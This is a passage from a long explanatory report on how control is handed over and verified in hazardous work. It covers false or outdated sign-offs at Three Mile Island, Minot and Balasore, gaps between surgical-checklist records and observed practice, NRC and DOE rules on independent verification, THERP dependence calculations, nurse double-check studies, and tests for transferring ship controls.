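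The plant had tested the emergency feedwater system two days earlier. The test required staff to close both valves and to open them again at the end, so the valves are often cited as a step that somebody signed off and never did. Investigators did not establish that. An operator testified that he distinctly remembered opening them. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, could not identify why they were closed and gave three likely explanations:

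- staff never reopened them after the test;
- staff reopened them, and control-room operators closed them by mistake in the first minutes of the accident;
- someone closed them by mistake from a control point elsewhere in the plant after the test.

Only the first explanation would make a sign-off for the reopening false. Under the other two, someone could have opened the valves, watched them open and signed truthfully, but the record would have been out of date by the time it mattered. The control panel had lights for both valves, but a maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. The commission found that the plant's owner had not adequately verified how staff carried out such tests. That criticism holds whichever explanation is right, because a proper check after the test would at least have ruled out the first.

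The NRC later called the valves "perhaps the most notorious example" of staff error making an event more severe. However, the commission that investigated the accident did not establish who had closed the valves or when. It concluded that eight minutes without emergency feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome, although the closed valves added to the operators' confusion. The relief valve that had stuck open did far more harm. Regulators still responded by requiring a second qualified person to verify that important equipment had been returned to service correctly.

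### Minot: a signature for twelve unarmed missiles

On 29 August 2007, an Air Force crew at Minot in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, six under each wing. The Air Force was retiring the missiles and meant to fly them to Barksdale in Louisiana without their nuclear warheads, but the six under one wing still had theirs.

The missiles hung in sixes on racks called pylons. Planners had substituted one pylon for another, but staff at the weapons store worked from an outdated schedule and took out a pylon that nobody had prepared. Air Force investigators found that people at several later stages had not made required inspections that could have caught the mistake. Each missile has a small window that lets an inspector see what is inside. Neither the store's staff nor the crew that towed the missiles to the aircraft examined every one. The bomber's radar navigator examined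 only the missiles under one wing, which had no warheads, and signed a manifest for 12 unarmed missiles.

That signature was accurate for the six missiles he had inspected. For the other six, he must have relied on what someone had told him or on trust in the people who had handled them before. Each earlier stage gave the next one a reason to think that the check had already happened, whereas in a chain of custody every holder is supposed to check afresh. Wong and Gerras heard of a similar weakness in much more ordinary inventories. A major told them that daily reports on weapons and other sensitive items regularly showed 100% accounted for, although nobody ever knocked on his door to check the serial numbers.

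The bomber stood overnight at Minot without the guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale in Louisiana the next day and stood there for hours more. Maintenance staff at Barksdale found the warheads about 36 hours after they left storage. Nobody along the way had used the stricter custody procedure for nuclear weapons, because nobody thought the bomber was carrying any.

Minot therefore combines an intentional, signed-for transfer of 12 missiles with an unintended transfer of six warheads. The paperwork helped to hide the warheads, since anyone who doubted the load could read that it was unarmed. This could have happened without anyone lying.

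### Balasore: was the reconnection memo early?

On 2 June 2023, the Coromandel Express ran into a stationary goods train near Balasore in eastern India. The crash also involved another passenger train. The Ministry of Railways' *Inquiry Report on Balasore Train Accident* (2023), a minister's answer in parliament, records 295 passenger deaths.

Technicians had been working on the signalling that day. For such work, Indian Railways requires one document when control is handed over and another when it is handed back. The signalling maintainer gives the station master a disconnection memo, takes out of use the interlocking (the system that keeps signals and track switches consistent with each other) and starts work. When the work is over, the system is declared live again in a reconnection memo, and the station master can resume signalling trains through the station.

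The evidence for press suggestions that the second memo came too soon is thin, because the only source is an unnamed Railway Board official. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that the Commissioner of Railway Safety, who led the official inquiry, had found the usual sequence, in which a disconnection memo was followed by the work and then by a reconnection memo after the work had ended. The same article repeats the unnamed official's claim to the Indian Express that signalling staff had continued to work after the reconnection memo, and that nobody had tested the system before letting a train pass. Both accounts include a reconnection memo, but they differ on whether the work was finished when it was issued.

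The minister gave parliament a different cause for the collision: lapses in an earlier alteration to the signalling circuits, and further lapses during replacement work on the day. He gave the same cause a year later in the Ministry of Railways' *Status of Balasore Rail Accident Enquiry Report* (2024). According to Business Standard's *'Lapses at multiple levels'*, wrongly labelled wires in an equipment box at a level crossing led to a mix-up during the maintenance. ThePrint, citing the commissioner's findings, reported that the signals then gave the express a false indication and it ran onto the loop line where the goods train stood.

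The records themselves are in dispute. The Wire's *Odisha Train Crash* describes a dissenting note by one of the five railway officials who made a preliminary inquiry. The official, a signalling engineer, hinted that someone might have tampered with records to cover up the sequence of events, though this was his suspicion and not a finding.

The timing of the memo may matter less than it seems. If the wires were wrongly labelled, a maintainer could have finished all the work he intended before signing and still left the signals dangerous. "Reconnected" can mean that the wires are back in their terminals or that the signals correctly show drivers the state of the track ahead, and only a test could have established the second.

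The argument over blame depended on the same ambiguity. The unnamed official said the station's operating staff were responsible because they had allowed a train through without a test. The commissioner's report put the primary responsibility on the signalling department. The maintainer is responsible if a reconnection memo certifies that the system works, but if the memo only returns the system for testing, the station master is responsible for what happens next.

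The Wire reported that about two months before the collision, the Railway Board had warned in a letter that staff were clearing signals without properly exchanging memos or checking that conditions on site matched them. After the collision, the board ordered that the first train following any reconnection must stop at the first stop signal, according to EastMojo's *Railways orders double locking of signalling assets* (2023). The order keeps the memo, but the first train can no longer rely on it.

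### How far records and practice differ in surgery

Accident investigators see the records that failed, so their cases cannot show how often records are wrong. Better evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have watched surgery and compared what they saw with what staff recorded. Many hospitals use a surgical safety checklist that the World Health Organization introduced in 2008. The team goes through one part before anaesthesia (sign-in), another before the first cut (time-out) and the last before the patient leaves the room (sign-out). Most of the checklist requires team members to tell each other things, as in a shift handover.

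Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found poor adherence to individual checklist items at a children's hospital and blamed how the hospital had introduced the checklist. At Flinders Medical Centre in Australia, the checklist forms in patients' records showed 100% compliance, but when Brown, Bermingham and colleagues observed the process for *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, staff carried it out correctly and completely in 3.5% of cases.

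The most detailed comparison comes from Copenhagen. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared video and sound recordings of 45 gynaecological operations with the electronic record of each operation. The operations took place in one operating room between August and October 2021, and the comparison covered each item on a local 28-item checklist. On average, the record showed 89% of the items as done, while the researchers observed 47% being done.

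| What the researchers compared | Recorded | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Flinders: whole checklist done correctly | 100% | 3.5% |
| Copenhagen: average share of items done | 89% | 47% |
| Copenhagen: sign-out took place | 93% | 80% |
| Copenhagen: team members introduced themselves at time-out | 96% | 7% |
| Copenhagen: patient's identity and procedure verified at time-out | 100% | 100% |
| Copenhagen: patient's identity verified at sign-in | 87% | 100% |

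The Flinders figure includes an operation only if everything was right, while the Copenhagen figure is an average over items, so the gap between 3.5% and 47% does not mean the Danish team was more careful. No operation in Copenhagen scored above 72% on video, so its observed rate would have been zero by the Flinders standard.

Møller and colleagues' Copenhagen measure also counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right stage. Staff had checked the anaesthesia machine and the oxygen monitor silently. They had counted instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before the final closure began. Patients were therefore safer than the 47% suggests. Silent checking cannot explain the missing introductions, although team members may have met earlier in the day. The evidence is clearer for sign-out. The records showed it in 42 operations and the cameras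 in only 36, so at least six records describe a sign-out that did not take place at the proper time.

Staff also left some completed checks unticked. They verified the patient's identity at all 45 sign-ins but ticked that item in only 39 records. This suggests careless ticking more than a wish to look good, as does a pattern in the sign-in data. Staff ticked five unrelated items, including the risk of heavy blood loss, antibiotics and the display of essential scans, in the same 31 operations and left all five blank in the other 14. On video, they mentioned the scans in one of the 45 operations. The most likely explanation is that some nurses ticked the whole block and others skipped it, although Møller and colleagues do not draw that conclusion.

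The working arrangements made this easy. The checklist was visible only on a computer screen, and only the operating-room nurses had permission to tick it. One nurse therefore recorded what the surgeons and anaesthetists had said, in effect signing for them. The eight-item time-out took 42 seconds or less in half of the operations.

Forty-five mostly planned operations in one operating room cannot establish a general error rate, and the staff may have behaved better because they knew about the cameras. Researchers elsewhere had similar suspicions. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013), based on 294 operations in British hospitals, started from the contrast between high compliance in hospital audits and weaker performance under observation. In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) collected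 854 observations from ten hospitals, in a state where hospitals had called the checklist standard practice.

Inflated records also make it hard to learn whether a procedure works. A study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found no effect on deaths or complications after the checklist became mandatory, although hospitals reported using it in 98% of operations. According to Møller and colleagues, critics replied that the 98% was self-reported. If teams had ticked the boxes without holding the conversations, the study had measured only the effect of filling in the form.

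### The case for keeping signatures

Despite these gaps, equipment data cannot replace signatures, because data on a valve's position doesn't show who was supposed to open it. A signature establishes who is responsible for a job before anything goes wrong, when people can still object. An incoming officer who has to sign for a ship with a doubtful steering system, for example, has an opportunity to refuse. The Balasore dispute would have been shorter if the memo had stated who was responsible for the test.

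Signing can also make people pause. Officers felt uneasy the first time they signed for a counselling session that never took place, but the unease faded, which shows how quickly an organisation can weaken this effect by overusing it. Wong and Gerras therefore want the Army to ask for an officer's word on important matters and use sampling or audits for minor ones. Their account of how distance makes false signing easier is also a reason to have people sign in front of the other party, as at an air traffic controller's desk, rather than tick a box alone afterwards.

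More precise wording would also help. "I saw the valve indicator at OPEN at 14:10" has only one meaning, and anyone who knowingly signs it falsely has to invent a detail. A line for a reading is also harder to fill in from habit than a tick box. But the Rancho Seco operators still filled in their log without checking, and a dishonest signer can make up a time as easily as Army officers made up dates. The NRC's rules for nuclear plants require two signatures, from qualified people who have each checked the equipment.

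## How much does an independent second check add?

Suppose a technician leaves a valve in the wrong position once in every 100 jobs, and a colleague who checks the valve overlooks such an error once in every 100. If the two lapses are independent, a wrong position goes uncorrected only once in 10,000 jobs. The NRC's requirement for two signatures is based on that hundredfold reduction. But inspectors at nuclear plants and researchers in hospitals have often found that the checker stood beside the person doing the job or heard that person's answer before checking. Some checkers appear to have signed without looking.

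### What makes a check independent

The US Department of Energy (DOE), whose contractors run many nuclear sites, has written detailed guidance on second checks. Its *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) counts a check as independent if the checker is not influenced by having watched or helped with the original act.

The checker must be a different person, since someone who has misread a label may well misread it again. The checker also needs training in checking that particular system, because experience operating it may not be enough.

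The check should come later, when the person who did the job is somewhere else. A checker who watches an operator read the step, find the label, turn the valve and mark the form will naturally assume all is well, even if both of them are at the wrong valve. Someone who arrives afterwards with the procedure and finds the valve from its label is likely to notice the mistake.

Hearing the first person's answer weakens the second check in a similar way. Sanford Israel's 1994 study for the NRC, *Review of Mispositioned Equipment Events*, describes a pump test at the River Bend plant in Louisiana. An operator handed a colleague the procedure, pointed to the valve switches and asked for an independent verification. The plant's rule required the checker to work without seeing or hearing the operator. NRC inspectors thought the operator did not realise that pointing could defeat the check.

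Finally, the checker has to observe the condition directly. DOE wants checkers to go to the equipment unless radiation or another hazard prevents it, because indicator lights on control boards have sometimes been wrong for long periods without anyone noticing. Readings can also mislead, because a circuit with another supply can show voltage even when a particular breaker is open.

A person checking a valve already knows what position to expect, because the procedure gives it. Calculations allow a stricter separation, because the checker can be required to produce a number rather than agree with an existing one. Before a reactor starts up, staff estimate how far they must withdraw the control rods to start a chain reaction. After errors in this estimate went unnoticed until startup was under way on at least two occasions, DOE told its reactor facilities to make two independent calculations.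 A manager has to reconcile any difference before startup.

The check must also leave the equipment as it was. DOE recommends checking a hand-operated valve by trying to turn it in the closing direction. A closed valve will not move, while an open one will move slightly, and the checker then puts it back. Checkers should never open a closed valve to test it, since even a small opening can release hazardous material into the pipe beyond. If the position seems wrong, the checker should stop and tell a supervisor instead of correcting it, because the checker may be mistaken.

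### Before, during or after the act

An independent check after the act works only if the error does no harm before someone finds it. A wrongly closed valve on a standby pump usually does no harm if the check comes before the plant needs the pump. But if a technician attaches a jumper (a temporary electrical connection) to the wrong terminals, it can immediately shut down critical equipment or set off a safety system.

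For jumpers, DOE therefore recommends concurrent verification. The technician and the checker identify the terminals separately and agree on what to do before the technician makes the connection, with the checker watching. The check is less independent because the two people are together, but it keeps some independence because each must find the right terminals alone.

Some work can't be checked after it is finished. Bolts on a cover may need tightening in a set order, but the finished cover doesn't show which order was used. Operators set some valves partly open by closing them fully, then counting turns as they reopen them. A checker who repeated this would replace the operator's setting instead of verifying it. The checker therefore has to be present when the bolts are tightened, and also when the valve is set unless marks on its stem show the correct position.

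A colleague who glances at a panel and agrees that it seems right is doing neither kind of check, because they have no list of items and no standard to compare them with. The glance takes almost no effort and may catch an obvious slip, but it is not enough to justify signing for a check.

| Kind of check | What the second person does | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | Finds and examines the equipment later, alone | Valve positions, tags and switches that can safely wait | Comes too late for an act with immediate effects |
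| Concurrent verification | Identifies the equipment separately, agrees on the act, then watches it and can stop it | Irreversible acts, and steps that leave no trace | The first person can lead the second into the same mistake |
| Colleague's glance | Looks without a list or a standard | Obvious slips in low-risk work | Nobody knows what the colleague examined |

Many transfers of control are like the jumpers' case, in that a delayed check would not help. A check ten minutes after Kirkella's transfer would have been too late to help the tug, so someone had to compare the levers beforehand. The Radisson's master was about to berth and could not have waited for a colleague with a checklist.

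### The rule after Three Mile Island

The NRC's rule is item I.C.6 of NUREG-0737, a list of changes the agency published in November 1980 in response to the accident. It requires a second qualified person to verify equipment controls such as tags, except where that would mean significant radiation exposure. When important equipment returns to service, a second qualified operator should verify that everything is in the right position. A plant may run a functional test instead, but only if the test is safe and can prove that every valve and switch involved is correctly set.

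NRC's *Task I.C*, a record of how the regulator dealt with the items on procedures, gives estimates of how much some of those items would reduce the risk of a core melt. It gives no such estimate for I.C.6 and notes only that the NRC had issued the requirements.

By June 1984 the NRC was complaining that staff errors continued at an excessive rate. It told plants in Information Notice 84-51 that two qualified people should each verify the equipment independently and initial or sign. One of them could rely on control-room instruments if the indication was positive and that person directly observed and recorded it. The NRC also warned against weak functional tests. For example, running a pump so that water circulates back to its source may not show whether the valves on the main route are open.

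Inadequate testing had already missed a fault at the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey. A valve there was supposed both to seal the reactor containment and to relieve a vacuum, but it was wrongly assembled and did neither properly. The plant tested the valve periodically, yet the reactor ran in breach of its operating limits for more than 21 months.

That summer, two NRC inspectors stationed at Browns Ferry in Alabama found errors in both checked and unchecked work. Paulk and Patterson (1984) reported that on 18 April an operator had hung a warning tag on the valve next to the intended one. A second person had verified the tag, but it stayed on the wrong valve until an inspector noticed on 9 July. The wrong valve did not appear on the plant's drawing.

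On 25 July an inspector found a disconnected damper in the control room's emergency ventilation. Staff had disconnected and reconnected the linkage during a test on 2 July, but nobody had independently verified the reconnection or run the system afterwards. Staff could not rely on the backup ventilation either, because its diesel generator was out of action.

A position paper by the NRC's regional office in Atlanta, attached to the inspectors' report, gives an example of an acceptable remote check. One person opens a valve by hand in the plant, and an operator in the control room sees the flow begin. The paper also says that some plants had applied the rule too narrowly. One did not apply it to the work of its instrument technicians, who then left a small cap off a pipe after calibrating a pressure sensor. The reactor ran at full power with an open path from the containment to the outside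 air.

It was not clear how much legal force the rule had, although the regional office promised to enforce it meticulously. At Turkey Point in 1993, staff found five valves closed after two operators had verified them as open. The operators said they had done the job together, although the plant's procedures required them to work separately. According to the inspection report, this did not violate NRC requirements.

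DOE's guide, from the same year, distinguishes independent from concurrent checks more clearly than the NRC's notice does. It allows facilities to exempt equipment if a wrong position would do no harm or an operator would know of it at once. DOE now lists the guide as archived, but the requirement behind it remains in DOE's *Conduct of Operations* (2026), an order approved on 5 August. Operators of the department's more hazardous nuclear facilities must specify which equipment and situations need independent verification, how staff should carry it out, and when, if ever, a concurrent check is enough. The order's heading for this requirement is "Interdependent Verification", apparently by mistake, since the text refers to independent verification. DOE's *Performance-Based Operations Assessment Overview* (2014) tells assessors to make sure that such checks are "truly performed independently".

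### Errors that passed two people

Ten years after the rule, the NRC fined the Catawba plant in South Carolina $100,000 for valves left in the wrong position. The case prompted a review by Israel, who collected more than 190 cases of wrongly positioned equipment at American plants between 1990 and 1993. Plants had reported about half of them, and NRC inspectors had uncovered the rest. In several cases, a second person had signed to confirm a condition that did not exist.

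| Plant | What the record said | Actual condition |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Two operators had signed for a cooling-water valve | It was closed instead of open, apparently for about a week, until an operator noticed a hot pump motor |
| Turkey Point | One operator had locked a valve closed, and a senior operator had verified it 17 minutes later | The valve was locked open |
| Braidwood | A technician and a checker had isolated a filter | They had gone to the valve room of the wrong reactor unit |
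| River Bend | A checker had confirmed the removal of a test fixture from a reactor monitor | The fixture was still there four months later |
| Comanche Peak | A checker had confirmed that four feedwater valves were shut after a test | All four were open, and staff had not done the preceding steps |

According to Israel, the checkers at Summer, Turkey Point, Braidwood and Comanche Peak had apparently signed falsely. He suggested motives including a hurry to restart the plant, boredom and reluctance to put on protective clothing. The evidence is strongest at Braidwood. Each visit behind the radiation barrier required a fresh set of clothing, and plant staff worked out that the checker had not taken enough sets to make all the visits. At Comanche Peak, another possible explanation is that someone left the valves open on purpose without telling the operator at the controls. The supervisor's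 turnover sheet had a note that the valves should be closed after staff recharged some nitrogen cylinders.

Practice also differed from the rule during ordinary work. Plant staff told Israel that the shift supervisor decided how to carry out a check. A second person went out afterwards with a checklist if there was time, and otherwise the checker accompanied the person doing the job. Instrument technicians generally worked with a companion who served as the "independent" verifier, partly because nobody could write out the steps of their fault-finding in advance.

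These cases cannot show how often second checks succeed, because an error that a checker catches and corrects seldom becomes a reportable event. Israel tried to estimate an overall error rate by assuming that each of 100 plants had 10,000 opportunities a year to leave something in the wrong position, or four million in four years. About 200 cases were known, which gives a rate of one in 20,000. One plant operator said that it recorded ten times as many cases as it had to report, which would raise the rate to one in 2,000. Both figures depend on the assumed 10,000, and neither separates the work of the checkers from the care of the people they checked. Israel concluded that the effect on safety was small and that no new rule was needed.

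### The mathematics of dependence

DOE's guide justifies independent verification by the small chance that two operators will independently make the same mistake. Engineers who estimate the risk of accidents need to know how likely both are to make the same mistake when they are not independent. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (NUREG/CR-1278, 1983) sets out the standard method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

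Let N be the probability that a checker working alone would miss an error. THERP gives five formulas for the probability that the checker will miss an error the first person has made, one for each level of the checker's dependence on that person. The table applies them to the technician and colleague in the example that opens this section, with N = 0.01 and a technician who errs in 1% of jobs. In a million jobs the technician makes 10,000 errors, and a fully independent checker would catch 9,900 of them.

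| Dependence | Probability that the checker misses the error | Value for N = 0.01 | Errors left in a million jobs | Share of the expected gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 0.01 | 100 | 0% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.0595 | 595 | 5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.151 | 1,514 | 14% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.505 | 5,050 | 50% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 100% |

Low dependence between the two people removes only 5% of the gain from a second check, but it leaves almost six times as many errors as full independence. A plant still gets most of the reduction in wrong valves, but an analyst who assumes that both people fail on the same job only once in 10,000 times underestimates the error rate almost sixfold. With high dependence, the underestimate is about 50-fold.

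All five formulas have the same form:

probability of a miss = d + (1 − d) × N

Here d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. It can be read as the share of occasions when the checker follows the first person into the error. On the other occasions, the checker works independently and misses the error with probability N.

The formula shows why telling checkers to be more careful may achieve little. Even a checker who never missed anything when working alone (N = 0) would miss half of the errors under high dependence. The handbook's estimate of N for a routine check with a written list is about 0.1, ten times the value in the example. Training that cut N to 0.01 would lower the chance of a miss under high dependence only from 0.55 to 0.505. Sending the same checker out later and alone, with no dependence, would lower it to 0.1 without the extra training.

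However, Swain and Guttmann chose the values of d by judgement rather than measuring them, and an analyst must also judge which level of dependence applies. The two operators at Turkey Point who set the valves together probably had high or complete dependence. A checker who comes an hour later with a fresh copy of the procedure might have low or no dependence.

Two checkers who never meet can also make the same mistake if they both rely on a wrong label or a drawing that omits a valve. In one of Israel's cases, all four flow-control valves in an emergency feedwater system were in the wrong position for four days, through 11 shift turnovers. Everyone probably assumed the valves were right because all four matched. Another person looking at the same panel would probably have assumed the same. A different method, such as measuring the flow, would have been more useful.

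### What happened when nurses double-checked medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them, and researchers have also observed these checks. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues, reports the largest gap between rule and practice. Observers in an Australian children's hospital followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to identify errors.

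The researchers counted a double-check as independent only if the nurses did not share information that could influence the second one. They called it primed if the first nurse did, for example by saying what the dose should be. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

| Check of the 3,563 doses | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
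| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors among these doses, although an audit that recorded only whether two nurses had checked would have shown the policy working very well. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the result does not prove that primed checks are useless. A modest benefit would also have been hard to detect, because only 231 doses lacked a full double-check. The study included only 36 independent checks, so it provides almost no evidence about how well independent checks work.

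Policy left the choice to the nurses for the other 1,577 doses, and they double-checked 416 of them. Among these 1,577 doses, the odds of an error were 29% lower with a double-check (interval 5% to 46%). Nurses who ask for a second opinion because they are unsure may get a more attentive check than nurses who follow a routine. But the medicines or patients nurses chose to double-check may also have differed from the rest, which an observational study cannot fully rule out.

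A trial can avoid this problem by assigning the checks at random. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check on the detection of medication errors* (2018), Douglass and colleagues planted two errors in a simulated emergency and studied 43 pairs of nurses. All the pairs assigned to double-check noticed that a vial contained the wrong drug, compared with 54% of those assigned to a single check. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, 33% of the double-checking pairs noticed, compared with 9% of the others. Double-checking caught both errors more often, but the trial was small and the difference for the dose could have been due to chance. Two-thirds of the double-checks still missed the wrong dose, perhaps because the nurses had to recalculate it, whereas they could read the drug's name on the vial.

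*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking led to fewer errors or less harm than single-checking. Few of the studies distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Most of this research therefore measures the effect of requiring two nurses, not the effect of two nurses working independently.

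Double-checking also takes a lot of time. In Westbrook's study, each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. Nurses are not available for other patients while they check a colleague's medicines.

### Does a second checker make the first one careless?

A technician who knows that a colleague will check the valve may take less care over it. The colleague, knowing that the technician is competent, may also check it less carefully. Something like this happened with the missile inspections at Minot. On this view, a second check could leave a plant with two people who are each less careful than one person working alone would be.

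The THERP figures show how much more careless the technician would have to become to cancel the benefit of a second check. With N = 0.01 and no dependence, the technician would have to make 100 times as many errors before the pair did worse than the technician working alone. The break-even point falls to about 17 times as many errors with low dependence, between six and seven with moderate dependence, and about two with high dependence. The objection is therefore weak if the check is truly independent, but strong for the kind of check that the Australian nurses usually made.

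It is harder to say how much less careful people become in practice when they expect a second check. Westbrook's team counted the errors that remained after any check, so its results reflect both any drop in the first nurse's care and the errors the second nurse caught, but cannot separate the two. Israel lists the motives of checkers who did not check, not of workers who relied on them.

In 1984 the NRC faced a different complaint, that independent verification took too much time and showed a lack of confidence in operators. It called this shortsighted because even the best operators occasionally make errors. That answers the worry about confidence but not those about time or carelessness, which are better reasons to reserve independent checks for equipment that matters. After inspectors criticised River Bend, the plant removed unnecessary verifications from its procedures, put the checks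 of restored equipment in a separate section at the end, and said it would hold each checker personally accountable.

Many plants responded to errors by telling staff to "Stop, Think, Act, Review". Self-checking may make the first person more careful, but Israel pointed out that it does not meet the requirement for an independent check. He found fewer plants that had changed the equipment. Some fitted marking rings to valves so that anyone could see the correct setting, and others installed alarms that alerted the control room when safety equipment was unavailable. Such an alarm does not become less reliable when someone else is also checking.

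## Which tests show, at the moment of handover, that control has moved?

On a moving ship or aircraft, a colleague's check afterwards comes too late, so the people who pass control have to test the transfer themselves while they can still undo it. A response test and a release test take a few seconds each, but they catch only some failures, so they should be part of a longer sequence that starts before control moves.

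### The sequence

The eight steps below combine practices from ships' bridges, cockpits and control rooms.

| Step | What people do | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One side asks for the handover and names the functions, such as "engine only" | A transfer that nobody intended, or one that is wider than intended |
| Offer | The giver agrees that the moment is suitable and mentions anything abnormal | A handover in the middle of a manoeuvre, or to someone unaware of a known fault |
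| Match the settings | The receiver sets each control to the value now in force | A sudden unwanted command when control moves |
| Accept | The receiver takes control at the new station and says so | Each side believing that the other has control |
| Response test | The receiver gives a small command for each function and watches the equipment | A failed transfer, or one that moved only some functions |
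| Release test | The giver moves the old control slightly, and both sides watch for any reaction | Two in control |
| Announce | The receiver tells everyone who gives orders or relies on them | Other people still treating the giver as the one in control |
| Record | Someone writes down who has control, since when, and what the tests showed | Later doubt about who was responsible |

Functions that are supposed to stay need testing as much as those that are supposed to move. On the John S. McCain, the order was to transfer only thrust control. The second sailor could have tested each throttle separately, and the helmsman could have turned his wheel slightly to check that he still had steering.

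A response test has to be small enough to do no harm but large enough to see. It should also use a movement that the equipment is not already making. The Jack Edwards kept veering to port, so a turn to port after an order to port would not have shown that control had moved. The receiver should watch the instrument closest to the machinery, such as the rudder angle indicator or the shaft speed, because a ship's heading responds late and can also change for other reasons, such as wind and current.

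The release test comes after the response test because moving the old control is safer once someone else is known to have command. On equipment that accepts only one station at a time, a successful response test makes it unlikely that the old station still works. On a training aircraft, where both sets of controls can be live, only a release test can show whether the old set still works. A master who has walked from one station to another has to walk back to do the release test, or ask a colleague to move the old lever.

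### Why the giver stays and the record waits

IMCA's *MAIB* (2023), a safety notice from a marine contractors' association, describes a British ferry that nearly ran aground because its master let go too early. The ferry had three consoles, each with a joystick. To transfer control, a person pressed a command button at the new console, then pressed it again to confirm. If the two joysticks did not match, a tone sounded and the transfer did not take place.

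The master was steering out of port from the starboard console when the helmsman pressed the button at the centre and the tone sounded. The master believed that control had passed and set his joystick to zero, but the tone continued. The starboard console probably still had command, so the zero setting would have gone to the propeller. Neither he nor the helmsman knew who had control, and the ferry slowed and swung to port. The bridge team tried to take control at each console, which passed it back and forth many times. They recovered by setting all the joysticks to zero and pressing the centre button twice, and the ferry backed away from the beach.

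Until the receiver's response test succeeds, the giver's station most likely has command. The giver should therefore keep a hand on the lever and keep controlling the vessel. If the test fails, the giver can still slow down or turn away while the receiver tries again.

The record comes last because any of the earlier steps can fail. If an officer signs when accepting control and the engine then fails to respond, the entry is false, and few people correct a form during an emergency. An entry made after the tests can also state what the signer saw, such as the shaft speed rising when the port lever moved. But a busy crew may forget the entry or misremember the time, so someone should note the time as control moves and write up the rest later. The announcement can't wait, because a pilot or lookout may need to speak within seconds to whoever has control.

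### Lights that are correct and still mislead

On the Canadian ferry Apollo, there was evidence in two rooms that a transfer of control had failed, but nobody put it together. As the ferry entered the port of Matane, the master pressed a button on the starboard bridge wing to transfer control of the bow thruster there from the main console. A broken wire stopped the transfer from starting, according to IIMS's *Bow thruster problems led to Apollo incident reveals TSB report*. The wire had probably broken shortly before the voyage, when the chief engineer opened the console to prepare for installing a thruster status light.

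*Master unaware of bow thrusters problems due to lack of mitigating measures* recounts an attempt to transfer control of a ship's thruster from the bridge console to the wing. While the ship was manoeuvring, the engine room crew saw on the ammeter that the thruster was drawing no current, and the chief engineer called the bridge to ask whether it was in use. The helmsman saw that the white and amber lights on the bridge console were lit and answered yes. Those lights correctly showed that the thruster was switched on and that the bridge console still had control of it, which was evidence that the transfer to the wing had failed.

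The helmsman was asked what was in use, but he answered from lights that showed only what was available. If he had asked the master to push the thruster control while the engineer watched the ammeter, together they would have carried out a proper response test. Sharing the test in this way is often the only way to do it when the receiver cannot see the machinery or hear it over the wind.

### Design aids

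Equipment that requires the levers to match before control can move either does the third step for the crew or blocks the transfer until they have done it. On the Kirkella, an engineer accepted control by pressing a button on a touchscreen while his pitch lever was set far ahead. The Maritime Executive's *Control Transfer Error Sent a Trawler into the Side of a Tug* gives the setting as 85%, and the British investigators' account gives it as 100%. The maker had sold more than 4,000 control systems of that type, most of them without the optional interlock that would have blocked the transfer. On ships without it, the people at both stations have to compare the settings themselves.

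The Radisson's old chains did more than an interlock because they moved the levers together, so their positions always matched. In an electronic system, small motors could do the same by making the idle levers follow the active one. The motors would add parts that can fail, but the officer would no longer have to match the levers while approaching a wharf.

A station's "in command" light should come on only when the propulsion or steering controller signals that it is following that station's commands. If pressing the button turns on the light, it shows only that someone has requested control. The relief valve light at Three Mile Island had the same defect, because it showed whether the valve had been signalled to close, not whether it had closed. Every station should also display the name of the station in command, because an unlit lamp can mean either that this station isn't in command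 or that the bulb has failed.

People must be able to see the indication from where they stand. The Radisson's lights were small, and the sun washed them out. IMCA notes that on the British ferry, moving the display panels had accidentally made it harder to see which console was in control.

On the British ferry, the alarm for a pending transfer stopped when the transfer timed out, and a crew hoping the transfer had worked could easily take the silence as confirmation. The Radisson's new alarm signals that a transfer is unfinished. If transfers can also time out on that system, it needs one sound for completion and a clearly different one for expiry.

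In an emergency, a crew needs to be able to take control at once, without matching levers or waiting for the other station. The control for this needs a cover or other guard, because an accidental touch could otherwise take control away from the person steering. On the cargo ship BBC Africa, the emergency steering override worked only while the master held the button down. This prevented anyone from leaving it on by accident, but it occupied one of his hands when he might need both.

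### The Radisson's lost minutes

The Radisson's master began his transfer about three minutes before he discovered that the port lever did nothing. The ferry was then making 10 knots, or about 5.1 metres per second, with roughly 250 metres to go:

250 ÷ 5.1 ≈ 49 seconds

That figure assumes a straight course at constant speed. The reported clock times allow nearly two minutes between the first pull on the lever and the impact, perhaps because the ferry slowed and turned, and because the times are rounded. With either estimate, the crew had time to try the other two stations but not to find out what was wrong.

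How early would a test have had to come? The latest safe distance from the wharf depends on the ferry's speed (v), the time the crew needs to notice the failure and retry (T), and the distance the ferry needs to stop once the engine responds (S):

latest distance = v × T + S

The published figures for the accident do not include T or S, so these values are only illustrative. If the ferry slows by 0.1 metres per second every second, it stops in about 130 metres. If the crew also needs 15 seconds to be sure that the engine is not responding and a minute to match the levers and try again, the latest distance is 5.1 × 75 + 130, or about 510 metres.

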